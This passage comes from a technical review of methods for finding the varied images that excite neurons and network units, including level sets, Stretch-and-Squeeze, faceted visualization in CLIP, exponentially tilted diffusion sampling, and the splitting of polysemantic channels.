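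The mouse's eyesight is poor, but it did not blur the images until they were all the same. A classifier that used the activity of many recorded V1 neurons distinguished two images from a set with a median accuracy of 80%, where guessing would give 50%. V1 activity therefore differed between the two images, even though the neuron under study responded strongly to both.

Photographs alone would rarely have provided such sets. Among 41 million crops of natural images, only 0.006% reached 85% of the best response in the fitted networks, and only 37% of neurons had more than 20 such crops. These crops resembled the optimized images but varied less.

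A fitted network could also have invariances of its own. In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) trained eight types of network on the same recordings from mouse V1. Two of them predicted the neurons' activity almost equally well, with correlations of 0.527 and 0.533. Yet a simple classifier could read the orientation of stripes from the internal activity of one network with 78% accuracy and from the other with only 61%. The internal units' sensitivity to phase also varied between networks.

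This is a reason not to treat the fitted network's hidden units as a map of the brain's circuits. It is less directly relevant to the diverse sets, which depend on the predicted response of a neuron at the network's output. But strong stimuli are so rare among photographs that the network's accuracy on ordinary pictures is little evidence that it predicts responses to strong stimuli well. The tests in living mice are therefore essential.

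Ding and colleagues also used their diversity index to study connections between neurons. Hubel and Wiesel's pooling model predicts that a neuron receiving a connection is more invariant than the neuron sending it. The data came from a mouse whose V1 activity had been recorded and whose V1 wiring had been mapped with an electron microscope. In 706 connected pairs, the receiving neuron's index was on average 0.16 higher than the sending neuron's, compared with a difference of 0.14 in pairs whose fibres ran close together without connecting.

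This gap is small. The receiving neurons were no more invariant on average than those in the comparison pairs, so the gap must come from the sending neurons. The less invariant sending neurons formed more connections and so appeared in more of the pairs. The analysis included only 19 sending neurons. The result is compatible with Hubel and Wiesel's model, but it doesn't show that several simple inputs produce a particular neuron's invariance.

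### What lies between the images of a set

If a unit responds strongly to every image in a finite set, then any description of what the unit responds to is wrong if it requires a feature that some of those images lack. The set doesn't prove that the unit also responds to images that fall between them.

A unit that takes the largest output of three simple cells with preferred phases of 0°, 120° and 240° responds fully at those phases, but at 60° its response is $\cos 60°$, or half the maximum. Three images at the preferred phases would look just like the set for a perfect complex cell.

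More images narrow the possibilities. Suppose that 20 patches are evenly spaced in phase, so that every phase is within 9° of a patch, and that each patch produces at least 85% of the maximum response. If the unit takes the largest output of several simple cells, each patch must be within about 32° of some cell's preferred phase. Every phase is therefore within about 41° of a preferred phase, and the response is at least about 76% everywhere on the circle. This guarantee depends on knowing how quickly the response of each part of the unit changes with phase. For a trained network or a neuron, one would have to generate the intermediate images and measure the responses.

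The average of two stimuli that excite a unit may not excite it, so it can be a misleading intermediate image. Baroni and colleagues point out that two striped patches of opposite phase average to a uniform grey, which doesn't excite a complex cell. Patches of intermediate phase do excite it, and they lie on a curved path between the two. For a unit with several invariances, it is even less clear how the stimuli that excite it are connected.

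The continuous family that they fit follows the path itself. Their network draws the image $I(z)$ for each position $z$ on the line or sheet, pixel by pixel. Training maximizes the following score, averaged over a grid of positions:

$$\frac{a(I(z_i))}{a_{\text{best}}}+c\,\log\frac{\frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{j\,\text{near}}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}{\frac{1}{N_-}\sum_{k\,\text{far}}\exp(s_{ik}/\tau)}.$$

The first part is the neuron's predicted response as a share of its best response. In the second part, $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the images at positions $i$ and $j$, and $N_+$ and $N_-$ count the near and far positions. This part keeps neighbouring images similar and distant ones different, and the settings $c$ and $\tau$ control its effect. Small random shifts of the grid during training make the network learn the positions between the grid points too.

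Baroni and colleagues tested the method on model neurons with known invariances. When the two ends of the line were joined into a circle, the images for a complex cell ran through all phases almost perfectly. With a plain line, they covered only some of the phases, because the objective pushes the images at the two ends apart. With a two-dimensional sheet, the method produced a single image for a simple cell and ignored one of the two dimensions for a complex cell. So, at least in these cases, it doesn't add false variation to fill the sheet. For selected neurons in macaque V1, it found an almost exact phase invariance.

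A continuous family of images also makes neurons easier to compare. Bashiri and colleagues note that isolated images are hard to compare across neurons whose receptive fields differ in size, position and orientation. Two neurons may tolerate exactly the same change but have no images in common. Their method first aligns the families by moving, rotating or resizing one neuron's images to suit another. If each neuron's images then strongly excite the other neuron, the two probably share an invariance.

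Both methods learn from a network's predictions, so a smooth family of images can still include some that the real neuron doesn't respond to. A family with one or two dimensions can also represent only part of a unit's invariance if the unit tolerates more kinds of change.

### Level sets and separate peaks

So far, invariance has meant that a response stays near its maximum. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, used a broader definition. They treat a neuron's response as the height of a landscape in which every point is an image. A level set contains all images that produce the same response:

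$$\Omega_c=\{x: a(x)=c\}.$$

On a map, a level set is a contour line. If 4,096 numbers describe an image, a typical level set has 4,095 dimensions. A neuron's response is constant on a level set, so even a highly selective neuron is invariant to an enormous range of changes. A simple cell, for example, responds equally to phases of 30° and −30°. The important facts are which changes leave the response the same and how strong that response is.

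Wang and Ponce recorded from early, middle and late areas of monkey visual cortex. For each recording site, they searched for the image that activated it most, then showed a grid of related images around it. For one neuron in a late area, the images that evoked 80% of the maximum response (a level set) formed a closed loop. A round object kept roughly the same shape along the loop while its colour ran through all the hues. The same neuron also responded to photographs of an orange, a green apple and brown toast, which supports the interpretation that it tolerates changes of colour. But the changes along a level set usually had no simple name. A diverse set of images may therefore represent a unit accurately even if people can't describe the set in words.

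They also searched level sets in a ResNet50 trained to resist small adversarial changes, using 60 units in each of six layers. Some searches started at a peak and others from random images. Both looked for images that had a specified activation but were as far as possible from the peak. In every layer, the searches from random images ended further from the peak on average, by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.6 in the middle layers and more in later ones. Wang and Ponce concluded that late units have several separate peaks, while ridges of strong activation partly connect the peaks of middle units. This conclusion depends on the assumption that a search from one peak can reach everything connected to it.

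Late units also had no especially flat direction around a single peak. In the layer before the output, the furthest images at a given activation were only about 1.8 times as far from the peak as the nearest ones. This ratio was much larger in middle layers. The variety of stimuli that excite a late unit may therefore come more from separate peaks than from a broad ridge around one peak. If so, a batch that starts from noisy copies of the best image is likely to miss most of that variety.

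### Images far from the best one

Tausani and colleagues search far from the best image with Stretch-and-Squeeze. If $x^*$ is the reference image and $F_k(x)$ lists the activations at stage $k$ of the network, its two objectives are

$$\max_x\,\lVert F_k(x)-F_k(x^*)\rVert_2 \quad\text{and}\quad \min_x\,|a(x)-a(x^*)|.$$

The evolutionary search runs for at most 500 rounds and varies the 4,096 numbers from which the generator makes each image. It needs only the measured responses to the images, not gradients. In principle, these responses could come directly from a living brain, without a fitted network. Tausani and colleagues have so far only simulated this, using a small sample of the units in a layer, and got similar images.

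For the 77 class units of the robust ResNet50, the images found with pixel distance were on average 271 away from the unit's best image. With colour values from 0 to 1, the largest possible distance is about 388, so a typical colour value had changed by about 0.7. The strongest rotations, shifts and resizings tested on the best image changed the pixels less and reduced the activation more.

The accompanying 34% loss of activation and the 90% threshold use different standards. The loss is relative to the best activation, whereas Tausani and colleagues let a search stop early once 90% of its current images matched or exceeded the strongest response to any of the 1.2 million ImageNet training photographs. An optimized image can excite a class unit much more than any photograph does, so it can lose a third of the best activation and still be an exceptionally strong stimulus.

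The same program can reverse the two objectives and look for small changes that greatly alter the response. Changes with an average distance of 72 reduced the activation by 111%, to below zero. So the unit tolerates some large changes but not some much smaller ones.

The images also differed reliably depending on whether the program measured distance in the pixels, a middle layer or a late layer. Using a few tens of numbers per image, a classifier identified which of the three was used almost perfectly for the standard network and more than 80% of the time for the robust one, compared with 33% for guessing.

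Tausani and colleagues then asked 25 people to sort the images into 12 categories, where chance accuracy was about 8%. This time the references were photographs. People recognized the robust network's images better than the standard network's at all three stages. For the robust network, recognition was best when distance was measured in pixels and declined when it was measured in deeper layers. For the standard network, recognition improved with depth and was best for the late layer. Other robust networks that classified the images showed much the same pattern as people.

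People recognized the robust network's best images about as well as natural photographs. Ordinary activation maximization, which produces only such images, would therefore have suggested that the network and people agree closely on what an object looks like. The images further from the best ones showed that the robust network also accepts changes, especially in its deeper layers, that make an object hard for people to recognize. This decline in recognition doesn't apply to every kind of robust training. When training limited the largest change to any single pixel value instead of the overall size of the change, networks trained in the same way recognized the images from deeper layers at least as well as those from pixel distance. Tausani and colleagues tested that version only with other networks as observers, not with people.

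## Steering towards a chosen facet and sampling many images

A search that pushes images apart can miss facets separated by images that activate the unit only weakly. Two other approaches don't depend on the distance between images. One steers the optimization towards a facet chosen in advance. The other samples images at random from a distribution that favours those that activate the unit strongly.

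### Steering with a linear probe

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first approach, called faceted feature visualization. It starts with a theme, such as faces, and a collection of photographs that show it. It then trains a linear probe on activations from the network's lower layers to tell these photographs from ordinary ones. The probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of those activations, and its weights $w$ show which ones indicate the theme.

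Let $g(x)$ be the list of lower-layer activations for an image $x$, and let $f$ be the rest of the computation, so that $f(g(x))$ is the activation of the unit under study. The search maximizes

$$f(g(x)) + w^\top\big(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\big).$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two lists. Each entry of $\nabla f$ is the rate at which the unit's activation changes with one lower-layer activation, so the product estimates how much each lower-layer unit contributes to the response. The probe's weights emphasise the contributions that indicate the theme.

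A simpler objective, $f(g(x)) + w^\top g(x)$, would reward the theme anywhere in the image, whether or not it excites the unit. Suppose that $f$ is linear and gives weight $a_j$ to lower unit $j$. The simpler objective gives that lower unit a total weight of $a_j + w_j$, while the published one gives it $a_j(1+w_j)$. For example, a happiness unit might give smiles, the word "joy" and noses weights of 1, 1 and 0, and a face probe might give them weights of 1, −1 and 1. The totals are then 2, 0 and 1 under the simpler objective, so the search draws noses even though they don't excite the unit. Under the published objective, the totals are 2, 0 and 0.

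Goh and colleagues found that the published objective gave far better images, and they believe this is because the gradient filters out irrelevant activations. They also saw a dramatic improvement when they used the product instead of the plain activations in the diversity term of *Feature Visualization*.

### Facets of units in CLIP

CLIP consists of an image network and a text network that OpenAI trained together to match pictures from the internet with their captions. Goh and colleagues examined the last convolutional layer of the image network, mainly in a mid-sized version. Many units in that layer respond to the same subject in very different forms. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him, spiders and a picture of the word "spider".

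OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a page that accompanies the paper, lists six themes (text, faces, logos, architecture, indoor scenes and nature) and an "any" option. Goh and colleagues trained the probe for the face theme on two collections of portraits. For the three scene themes, they used a collection of labelled scene photographs.

The face theme worked well for units that respond to emotions. The steered images show smiling, crying or wide-eyed shock, depending on the unit. These units also respond to body language, drawings and words. The surprise unit, for example, responds to "OMG!" and to faces that are mostly hidden. Someone who saw only the face images might mistake such a unit for a detector of facial expressions.

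Goh and colleagues also classified a sample of 50 units from this layer. They judged 38 interpretable and nine polysemantic with interpretable facets, and could not interpret the other three. They based these judgements on optimized images, photographs and rendered words together, so the counts don't measure how much steering helps. They had trouble getting feature visualization to work on the largest CLIP models and did not know why.

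Steering can show only the facets that someone has thought to name. The six themes don't include vehicles, so if a unit responds to cats and cars, the cars might never appear. A theme must also be something that a weighted sum of lower-layer activations can detect. The search returns an image for every theme, even those the unit doesn't respond to. Comparing the unit's activation with and without steering would identify these themes.

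Within a theme, however, the optimization still determines the details. An early optimized image of CLIP's unit for South Africa contained the word "Imbewu". Goh and colleagues did not recognize the word, so it cannot have come from their expectations about the unit. They learned that it is the title of a South African television drama.

### Exciting a second unit at the same time

The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes another way to steer, in which the search maximizes the activations of two units at once. This needs neither a probe nor photographs. Pairing the bird unit with the apron unit produced one image of a bird, and pairing it with the candle unit produced a different one. Each of the 1,000 class units has 999 possible partners, so the method can easily produce many images.

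Maximizing the combined activation of a unit and a partner unit can separate facets only if they differ in something a partner detects. Red and yellow peppers will not separate unless some partner responds more to one colour than the other. The total can also rise while the bird unit's activation falls, for example when the search gains 6 from the apron unit and loses 5 from the bird unit. Each image therefore needs the bird unit's own activation reported with it.

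Even when that activation is high, the second object may just be next to the first. An image of a bird beside an apron is evidence that the bird unit can still activate strongly when an apron is present, but it is evidence of another facet only if the bird itself looks different.

### Sampling with an image model

Random sampling needs no list of themes or partners. Nguyen and colleagues arrived at it after using a generator, a network that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a realistic picture, for ordinary activation maximization. They changed the code instead of the pixels until the picture activated the chosen unit. The resulting pictures looked much more natural than earlier ones but varied little, and they resembled the nine validation photographs that activated the unit most.

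In 2017 they published a version that samples, called Plug and Play Generative Networks. Written for pixels rather than codes, each step is

$$x \leftarrow x + \epsilon_1\frac{\partial \log p(y=c\,|\,x)}{\partial x} + \epsilon_2\frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial x} + \text{noise}.$$

The first gradient raises the network's probability for class $c$. The second makes the image more probable under a model of natural images. The random noise keeps changing the image, so the process visits many suitable images instead of settling on one. Nguyen and colleagues report that this increased the variety, but they list added noise among the techniques with limited success in their survey.

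The class probability can't exceed 1, so it barely separates two images that the network classifies with 99% and 99.9% confidence, even if one excites the class unit much more. As a result, if the network confidently recognizes all of a class's images in the image model, a facet that makes up 10% of those images will also make up about 10% of the samples.

### The closest distribution to natural images

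Zhou and colleagues use the activation itself, which has no such ceiling. They begin by defining the distribution from which a method should sample. Let $p$ be the distribution of natural images, $s(x)$ the activation and $q$ the distribution of the samples. The average activation under $q$ must reach a chosen level $m$, and $q$ should otherwise stay as close to $p$ as possible. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$, which is the average of $\log(q/p)$ over samples from $q$. It is zero if the two distributions are the same. The solution is

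$$q_\beta(x)=\frac{p(x)\exp(\beta s(x))}{Z(\beta)},$$

where $Z(\beta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This operation is called exponential tilting. The number $\beta$ sets its strength, and the right value is the one at which the average activation equals $m$.

A short calculation shows why no other distribution does better. For any $q$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)=\mathrm{KL}(q\|q_\beta)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_q[s]-\log Z(\beta).$$

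If $q$ meets the requirement, its average activation $\mathbb{E}_q[s]$ is at least $m$, so the last two terms sum to at least $\beta m-\log Z(\beta)$, which is the divergence of $q_\beta$ from $p$. The remaining term, $\mathrm{KL}(q\|q_\beta)$, is never negative and is zero only if $q$ is $q_\beta$.

The obvious alternative to tilting is the fixed cutoff, which Zhou and colleagues object to. In a toy simulation, they compared the two methods at equal average activation. They measured how far each method moved from the original distribution by the largest change in any event's probability. At the highest activation level tested, this was 0.51 for tilting and 0.62 for the cutoff.

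Tilting stays closer partly because it includes images that activate the unit only weakly. Goh and colleagues note that activations tend to become exponentially rarer as they get stronger. Suppose a unit's activations on natural images follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and the target average is 5. A cutoff that keeps only images with activations above 4 achieves this. Tilting with $\beta=0.8$ does too, but 18% of its samples fall below 1, the average for natural images.

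The strength is also hard to set in this example because the average activation is $1/(1-\beta)$, which is 5 at $\beta=0.8$, 10 at 0.9 and 20 at 0.95.

### What happens to two facets as the tilt increases

Tilting changes how often each facet appears. Suppose 90% of natural images show a common facet with an activation of 5, and the other 10% show a rare facet with an activation of 7. At $\beta=1$, the weights are $0.9e^5$ and $0.1e^7$, a ratio of 0.90 to 0.74, so the shares become 55% and 45%.

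| $\beta$ | Share of common facet | Share of rare facet | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 77% | 23% | 5.5 |
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 5.9 |
| 2 | 14% | 86% | 6.7 |
| 3 | 2% | 98% | 7.0 |

Samples drawn with a weak tilt include too few images of the rare facet, while a strong tilt leaves almost none of the common facet. Activation maximization corresponds to the limit of very large $\beta$, where only the rare facet remains, even though the unit responds to the common facet 71% as strongly as to the rare one.

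Small sets make this worse. At $\beta=2$, there is a 54% chance that none of four samples shows the common facet, and it takes 20 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Sampling at several values of $\beta$ helps when the facets give different activations. If both gave the same activation, tilting of any strength would leave their shares at 90% and 10%, so only a larger sample would help.

One of CLIP's units for regions of Africa behaves much like the example. Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 images that excite it to different degrees, without seeing the activations. The strongest responses were mostly to flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium responses, which are far more common, were mostly to people of African descent. A strongly tilted sample would probably show flags and names and leave out most of what excites the unit in ordinary use.

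The common facet can keep a larger share as $\beta$ increases if its images vary in how strongly they activate the unit. Suppose its activations are normally distributed with mean 5 and standard deviation 1, while the rare facet always gives 7. The common facet's share at $\beta=2$ is then 55% instead of 14%, because the tilt favors its strongest images. The shares therefore depend on how activations are distributed within each facet.

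### Sampling the tilted distribution by diffusion

Zhou and colleagues draw their samples with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. At step $i$, the model predicts the finished image $\hat{x}_0$ from the current noisy image $x_i$ and computes a slightly less noisy image $x'_{i-1}$, which includes some fresh noise. The program passes $\hat{x}_0$ through the network under study and adds the gradient of the activation:

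$$x_{i-1}=x'_{i-1}+\zeta_i\,\beta\,\nabla_{x_i}s(\hat{x}_0).$$

The setting $\zeta_i$ scales the gradient at each step. Neither network needs further training. Runs differ in their starting noise and in the noise added along the way, so they can end at different facets.

An earlier method, DiffExplainer, also uses a diffusion model but changes the text prompt until the resulting images activate the unit, so it can produce only images that some prompt can generate. Zhou and colleagues argue that this makes the method better suited to class units than to internal features, many of which are hard to describe in words.

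They prove that their procedure targets the tilted distribution under certain conditions, but it relies on an approximation. Exact sampling would average $\exp(\beta s)$ over all the finished images compatible with a noisy image, whereas the procedure evaluates the activation of a single predicted image. Early in sampling, that prediction may be a blurred mixture of two facets, with an activation that matches neither facet's. The shares of the facets could therefore differ from those in the table. The sampling is also slower than ordinary optimization and needs more memory.

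### Results for DINOv3

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on a large convolutional version of DINOv3, a network that learned from images without labels. They used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to extract features from one layer, and visualized these features rather than single units. They chose 100 features at random from those with high activations and compared the method's samples with images from DiffExplainer and from MACO, a recent form of activation maximization. They tuned every method to reach roughly the same activation as the four ImageNet photographs that activated the feature most.

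Image quality was measured automatically with QualiCLIP and NRQM. Four people and two language models also looked at four images for each feature and method without knowing which method had produced them. They described what the images had in common and scored from 1 to 4 how clear it was.

| Method | Average activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Clarity, human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 0.42 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
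| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 0.33 | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| Tilted sampling | 16.2 | 0.58 | 6.8 | 2.9 |

People found the tilted samples clearer at a similar activation, and both language models also ranked them first. The samples did barely better than DiffExplainer on NRQM. The study had only four human raters, and Zhou and colleagues call it a pilot.

None of these scores measures how varied the samples are. The variance that the study reports, 0.25 for tilted sampling and 0.29 for MACO, measures how much the raters' descriptions differed from one another, weighted by their scores. The ratings may have penalized variety. A rater who saw two cats and two cars would struggle to name a shared meaning and would probably give a low score, even though those images would correctly represent a feature that responds to both.

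The choice of activation level also reduces variety. The four strongest photographs come from a collection of more than a million, so matching their activation requires a strong tilt toward high activation. In the example with two facets, an average activation of 6.9 would leave the common facet with 5% of the samples. Measuring variety would require drawing many samples per feature at several activation levels and counting the facets among them.

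Zhou and colleagues also combined sampling with steering by adding a second score to the exponent, which uses CLIP to measure how well an image matches a fixed text. Across four examples, this score rose from 4 to 41 and the content of the images changed greatly, while the feature's activation stayed between 16 and 18. They treat the change as a distortion, since the text now determines much of the picture. It is also useful for finding facets, because it shows that very different images can excite the feature about equally. However, the text score rewards the text's theme wherever it appears, without the gradient filter that Goh and colleagues use, so part of each picture may have nothing to do with the feature.

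### What belongs to the unit and what to the image model

In the tilted distribution, two images with the same activation receive the same factor $\exp(\beta s)$, so their relative probabilities are the same as in $p$. Tilting therefore changes how often each level of activation occurs, but the image model still determines the distribution of images at each level.

Suppose the unit that responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch detects only the bird. If 80% of the image model's pictures at a given activation also contain a branch, so will 80% of the tilted samples at that activation. Like photographs, the tilted samples therefore leave it unclear whether the branch contributes to the activation. Comparing them with untilted samples would not settle this, because tilting makes branches more frequent along with birds. To find the cause, one has to remove the branch from a sample and measure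 the activation again.

If a sampled picture of a cat and a sampled picture of a car both strongly activate the unit, then the unit responds to both, whatever produced the images. The proportion of cats to cars among the samples is much weaker evidence about the unit, because an image model trained on more pictures of cars would give a different proportion. Repeating the sampling with a second image model would show how much the proportion depends on the choice of model.

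The samples will leave out stimuli to which the image model assigns almost no probability. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image model can miss unnatural patterns to which the network responds. Activation maximization from noise can still find such patterns, though people may have trouble recognizing what they show.

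## Telling one varied concept from several unrelated ones

If pictures of a cat and a car both strongly activate a unit, the unit may detect two unrelated things or one property that the pictures share. Two units from the early work show how hard it can be to tell which.

Optimizing for channel 55 of mixed4e, a layer of GoogLeNet, with the diversity term produced cats, foxes and cars. *Feature Visualization* describes the channel as responding to two types of animal face and to car bodies. Cats and foxes both have ears, fur and whiskers, but it is hard to name anything they share with cars that most other things lack.

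The other is unit 22 of fc6, the first fully connected layer of CaffeNet. The photographs that activate it are at least as varied, but optimization produced nearly the same picture every time.

### Rival readings of the underwater unit

The 15 photographs that activate unit 22 most strongly include turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks, so Nguyen and colleagues suggested that the unit might detect "something underwater". But when they clustered the 1,000 photographs that activate it most, they also found bells, human faces and trucks. When they started the search from the averages of these clusters, the search kept returning something like a turtle wearing goggles.

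They considered several explanations, some of which could be true together. The unit may respond to a mixture of concepts that ten clusters were too few to separate. It may detect an abstract concept, such as being underwater, that helps the network recognize many classes. It may detect a roughly circular outline, vaguely resembling goggles, that appears in most of the photographs. Or it may be part of a distributed code, in which only the combined activity of many units identifies what a picture shows, so the unit's own response would have no simple description.

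To find out which parts of the photographs mattered, Nguyen and colleagues made heatmaps with two methods, layer-wise relevance propagation and deconvolution. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the unit's activation among the units of the preceding layer according to how much each contributed, and repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels. It highlighted the outlines of divers, sharks and turtles, but also those of a metal bell, human heads and car wheels. The deconvolution heatmaps were too noisy to show which regions were important.

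The heatmaps fit every explanation. A unit that detects round outlines would produce them, and so would a unit that recognizes several kinds of object by their outlines. A heatmap shows where in a picture the activation comes from, but not which property of that region causes it. Plain circles on a grey background would test the outline explanation more directly. The bells and trucks are evidence against "something underwater" only if they activate the unit strongly, and ranking in the top 1,000 doesn't guarantee that.

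The definition of a concept also doesn't settle whether a unit represents one concept or several. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable piece of information identifiable across different instances or contexts. "Turtle" meets this definition, and so do "something underwater" and "round outline". A unit seems to mix more concepts when one has narrower concepts in mind.

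### Superposition as one cause of mixtures

Nelson Elhage and colleagues proposed an influential account of such mixtures in 2022. When a network needs to represent more features than a layer has units, it can use superposition, in which each feature has its own direction, meaning its own combination of activations across the units, and these directions overlap. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares such a network to a compressed version of a much larger network whose units each have a single meaning.

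Suppose a layer with two units represents three features. A cat produces the activations (1, 0), a tree (0, 1) and a car (0.71, 0.71). The first unit responds fully to cats and at 71% to cars, although the two are unrelated. A unit in the next layer can still detect cars by multiplying both activations by 0.71 and adding them. This gives 1 for a car and 0.71 for a cat or a tree, so a threshold of 0.8 separates them. But a cat beside a tree produces (1, 1) and a sum of 1.42, which also exceeds the threshold and would be wrongly classified as a car.

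Superposition therefore works best for features that seldom occur together. If it is the reason a unit is mixed, the unit's facets should tend to come from different kinds of scene, which makes them look especially unrelated in a diverse set.

Besides superposition, another possible cause is that a network has enough units for its features but represents them along directions that don't line up with single units. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes another kind of mixture in networks with more units than features. The directions for mutually exclusive concepts pointed partly away from each other, so the direction for "red" also meant "not green and not blue".

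Olah and colleagues concluded from examples like channel 55 that single units may not be the right way to divide up a network. They also found that randomly chosen directions often seem interpretable, though less often than single units do. Units are therefore still worth studying, and finding a mixed one is a reason to examine what feeds into it.

### What drives the response

A unit computes a weighted sum of the activations in the preceding layer. If $W$ lists its weights and $q$ lists those activations for one image, then the contribution vector is

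$$c = W \odot q,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Each entry is the upstream contribution of one unit. The entries add up to the unit's response, apart from a constant called the bias.

Two images can produce the same response through different contributions. In the following example, all four weights are 1 and the bias is 0.

| Image | Contributions | Response | Cosine with the first view |
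|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, first view | 3, 2, 0, 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Dog, second view | 2, 3, 0, 0 | 5 | 0.92 |
| Car | 0, 0, 2, 3 | 5 | 0 |

The response is 5 each time, so its size doesn't distinguish the car from the dog, but the contributions of the upstream units do. Both views of the dog activate the unit through the same two upstream units, while the car activates it through the other two.

The weights matter because the preceding layer also detects features that don't affect the unit. Suppose that a fifth upstream unit detects sand, with an activation of 10 in beach pictures and a weight of 0. The activations for a dog and a car on the beach are then (3, 2, 0, 0, 10) and (0, 0, 2, 3, 10), with a cosine of 0.88, so the two pictures appear similar. Multiplying by the weights removes the sand activation and brings the cosine back to 0. Clusters of contributions therefore depend less on the photographs'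 backgrounds than clusters of plain activations, such as fc7 codes.

### Clustering activations, then contributions

An early method of separating the concepts in a channel used plain activations. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) studied a late layer of Inception V3, a successor to GoogLeNet. For each channel, they took the 100 images that activated it most, recorded each image's average activation in each of the layer's 2,048 channels, and grouped images with similar activations. The user sets how far apart two groups must be to count as separate. After removing outliers and groups with fewer than five images, they averaged the activations in each remaining group to get a direction they call a concept vector.

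Channel 35 responded to apples, to sports scenes and, in three images, to a net-like pattern. The method discarded the net images because there were too few of them, and only 52 of the 100 images remained in the two final groups. O'Mahony and colleagues then used Lucent to optimize images for the channel and for each concept vector. The image for the channel was uninterpretable. The image for one concept vector showed round shapes with the hollow around an apple's stem, and the image for the other showed large green squares like playing fields.

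These pictures are easier to read but weaker evidence about channel 35. Each one maximizes a combination of 2,048 channels that are typically active for apples or for sports. An apple in the picture confirms that the combination represents apples, but not that apples activate channel 35.

O'Mahony and colleagues also asked eight people, three of them experts, to find the odd image out among images for the same concept. They were right every time. The odd image activated a different concept vector, in some cases one from the same channel. This shows that the groups are coherent but not that they are unrelated, because people would also find a green pepper among red ones.

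Another channel, which responded to underwater scenes, nearly repeated the CaffeNet puzzle. The method divided the scenes into scuba divers and general scenes, such as coral. A larger distance setting merged the two groups, so for this channel at least, the number of concepts depends on a setting the user chooses. O'Mahony and colleagues suspected that some concepts vary continuously instead of coming in separate pieces.

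Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, clustered contributions instead. They studied the penultimate layer of three ResNets and took the 100 images that most activated each channel. They estimated the contributions by multiplying each upstream activation by the gradient of the channel's activation, which for a weighted sum is the weight. K-means then divided the images into two groups, each of which defines a "virtual" unit. The network stays the same, and a new image belongs to the group whose contributions are more similar to its own.

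Dreyer and colleagues split the images that activate one ResNet-50 channel into printed letters and orcas, and those for another into lipstick and wild boar. To check the groups, they cropped each photograph to the part that activated the channel and used CLIP to compare the crops. The crops were more similar within groups, and more different between them, than when the researchers clustered plain activations. For a channel that responds to vegetation on the horizon, the plain activations also changed with any aeroplanes or boats in the picture.

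Splitting channels in two markedly improved only a few hundred of the 2,048 in ResNet-50 by the CLIP measure, and Dreyer and colleagues concluded that most channels are fairly monosemantic, meaning that they respond to a single concept. O'Mahony and colleagues, however, had found some polysemanticity in most of the channels they examined. The two studies used different networks and different standards for what counts as a separate concept, so neither gives a reliable figure for how common polysemantic channels are.

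### Triangles in dog ears and toy windmills

Dreyer and colleagues also found cases in which contributions and appearance grouped the images differently. Channel 271 of ResNet-50 responds to dogs and to toy windmills. CLIP separates the two, as a person probably would, but the contributions do not follow this division. The channel seems to detect a triangular shape found in both dog ears and windmill sails. Someone who saw only a diverse set with dogs and windmills might call the channel polysemantic, although it may detect a single simple shape.

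The goggles outline for the CaffeNet unit is the same kind of explanation, and contributions from upstream units could help to test it. Bells, heads and wheels should activate the unit through similar upstream units if it detects a round outline, but their contributions should differ if it mixes several concepts.

A direct comparison would need to correct for position. Unit 22 is fully connected, so it has a separate weight for every channel at every position of the last convolutional layer. The same circle elsewhere in the picture therefore contributes through different upstream units, and the cosine could be close to 0 even if only the outline matters. Summing each channel's contributions over all positions would remove most of this effect. Size is harder to correct for, because a large circle and a small one may excite different channels.

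Clustering contributions also failed when many of the strongest photographs came from one class, such as lacewings. Those photographs were so similar that they formed one group, leaving everything else in the other. Dreyer and colleagues also found channels with one concept or three, which k-means still split into two groups.

### Splitting a channel inside the network

A virtual unit only sorts images and isn't part of the network, so activation maximization can't generate an image for it directly. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Robin Hesse and colleagues, instead replaces one channel with new ones that the network computes.

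The method first looks for channels that matter for at least two ImageNet classes. For each class, it averages the contributions to the channel over the training images. If the cosine between the two averages is below 0.5, the channel counts as polysemantic. Channel 1660 in the penultimate layer of ResNet-50 matters for "digital clock" and "cauliflower", with a cosine of 0.47. It therefore counts as polysemantic, but with a threshold of 0.45 it would count as having one concept.

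Hesse and colleagues then make two copies of the channel. From the clock copy, they delete the connections that matter mainly for cauliflowers, and from the cauliflower copy those that matter mainly for clocks. Connections that belong clearly to neither class remain in both copies. Adding the copies would count these shared connections twice, so a third channel computes their total and the network subtracts it. The sum equals the original channel:

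$$(\text{clock}+\text{shared})+(\text{cauliflower}+\text{shared})-\text{shared}.$$

On photographs not used in the splitting, the clock copy responded to clocks much as the original did and hardly at all to cauliflowers, and the other copy did the reverse. Across all qualifying channels, the matching copy reached 114% or 125% of the original activation on average, while the other copy stayed slightly below zero. The third channel contributed almost nothing.

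The split also improved the optimized pictures. The picture for the original channel contained both cauliflower patterns and parts of clocks, while each copy's picture showed mainly one or the other. Faint cauliflower patterns remained in the clock picture, perhaps because the copies still shared many connections.

The method needs class labels, so it suits late layers better than early ones. Class labels would not help identify a channel that mixes two textures found in all kinds of photographs. The method also handles only two concepts at a time.

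### DUNE

*DUNE* ("disentangling units with no error"), by Doğukan Bağcı, Hesse and colleagues, works without labels and uses the contributions to determine how many parts to divide a unit into.

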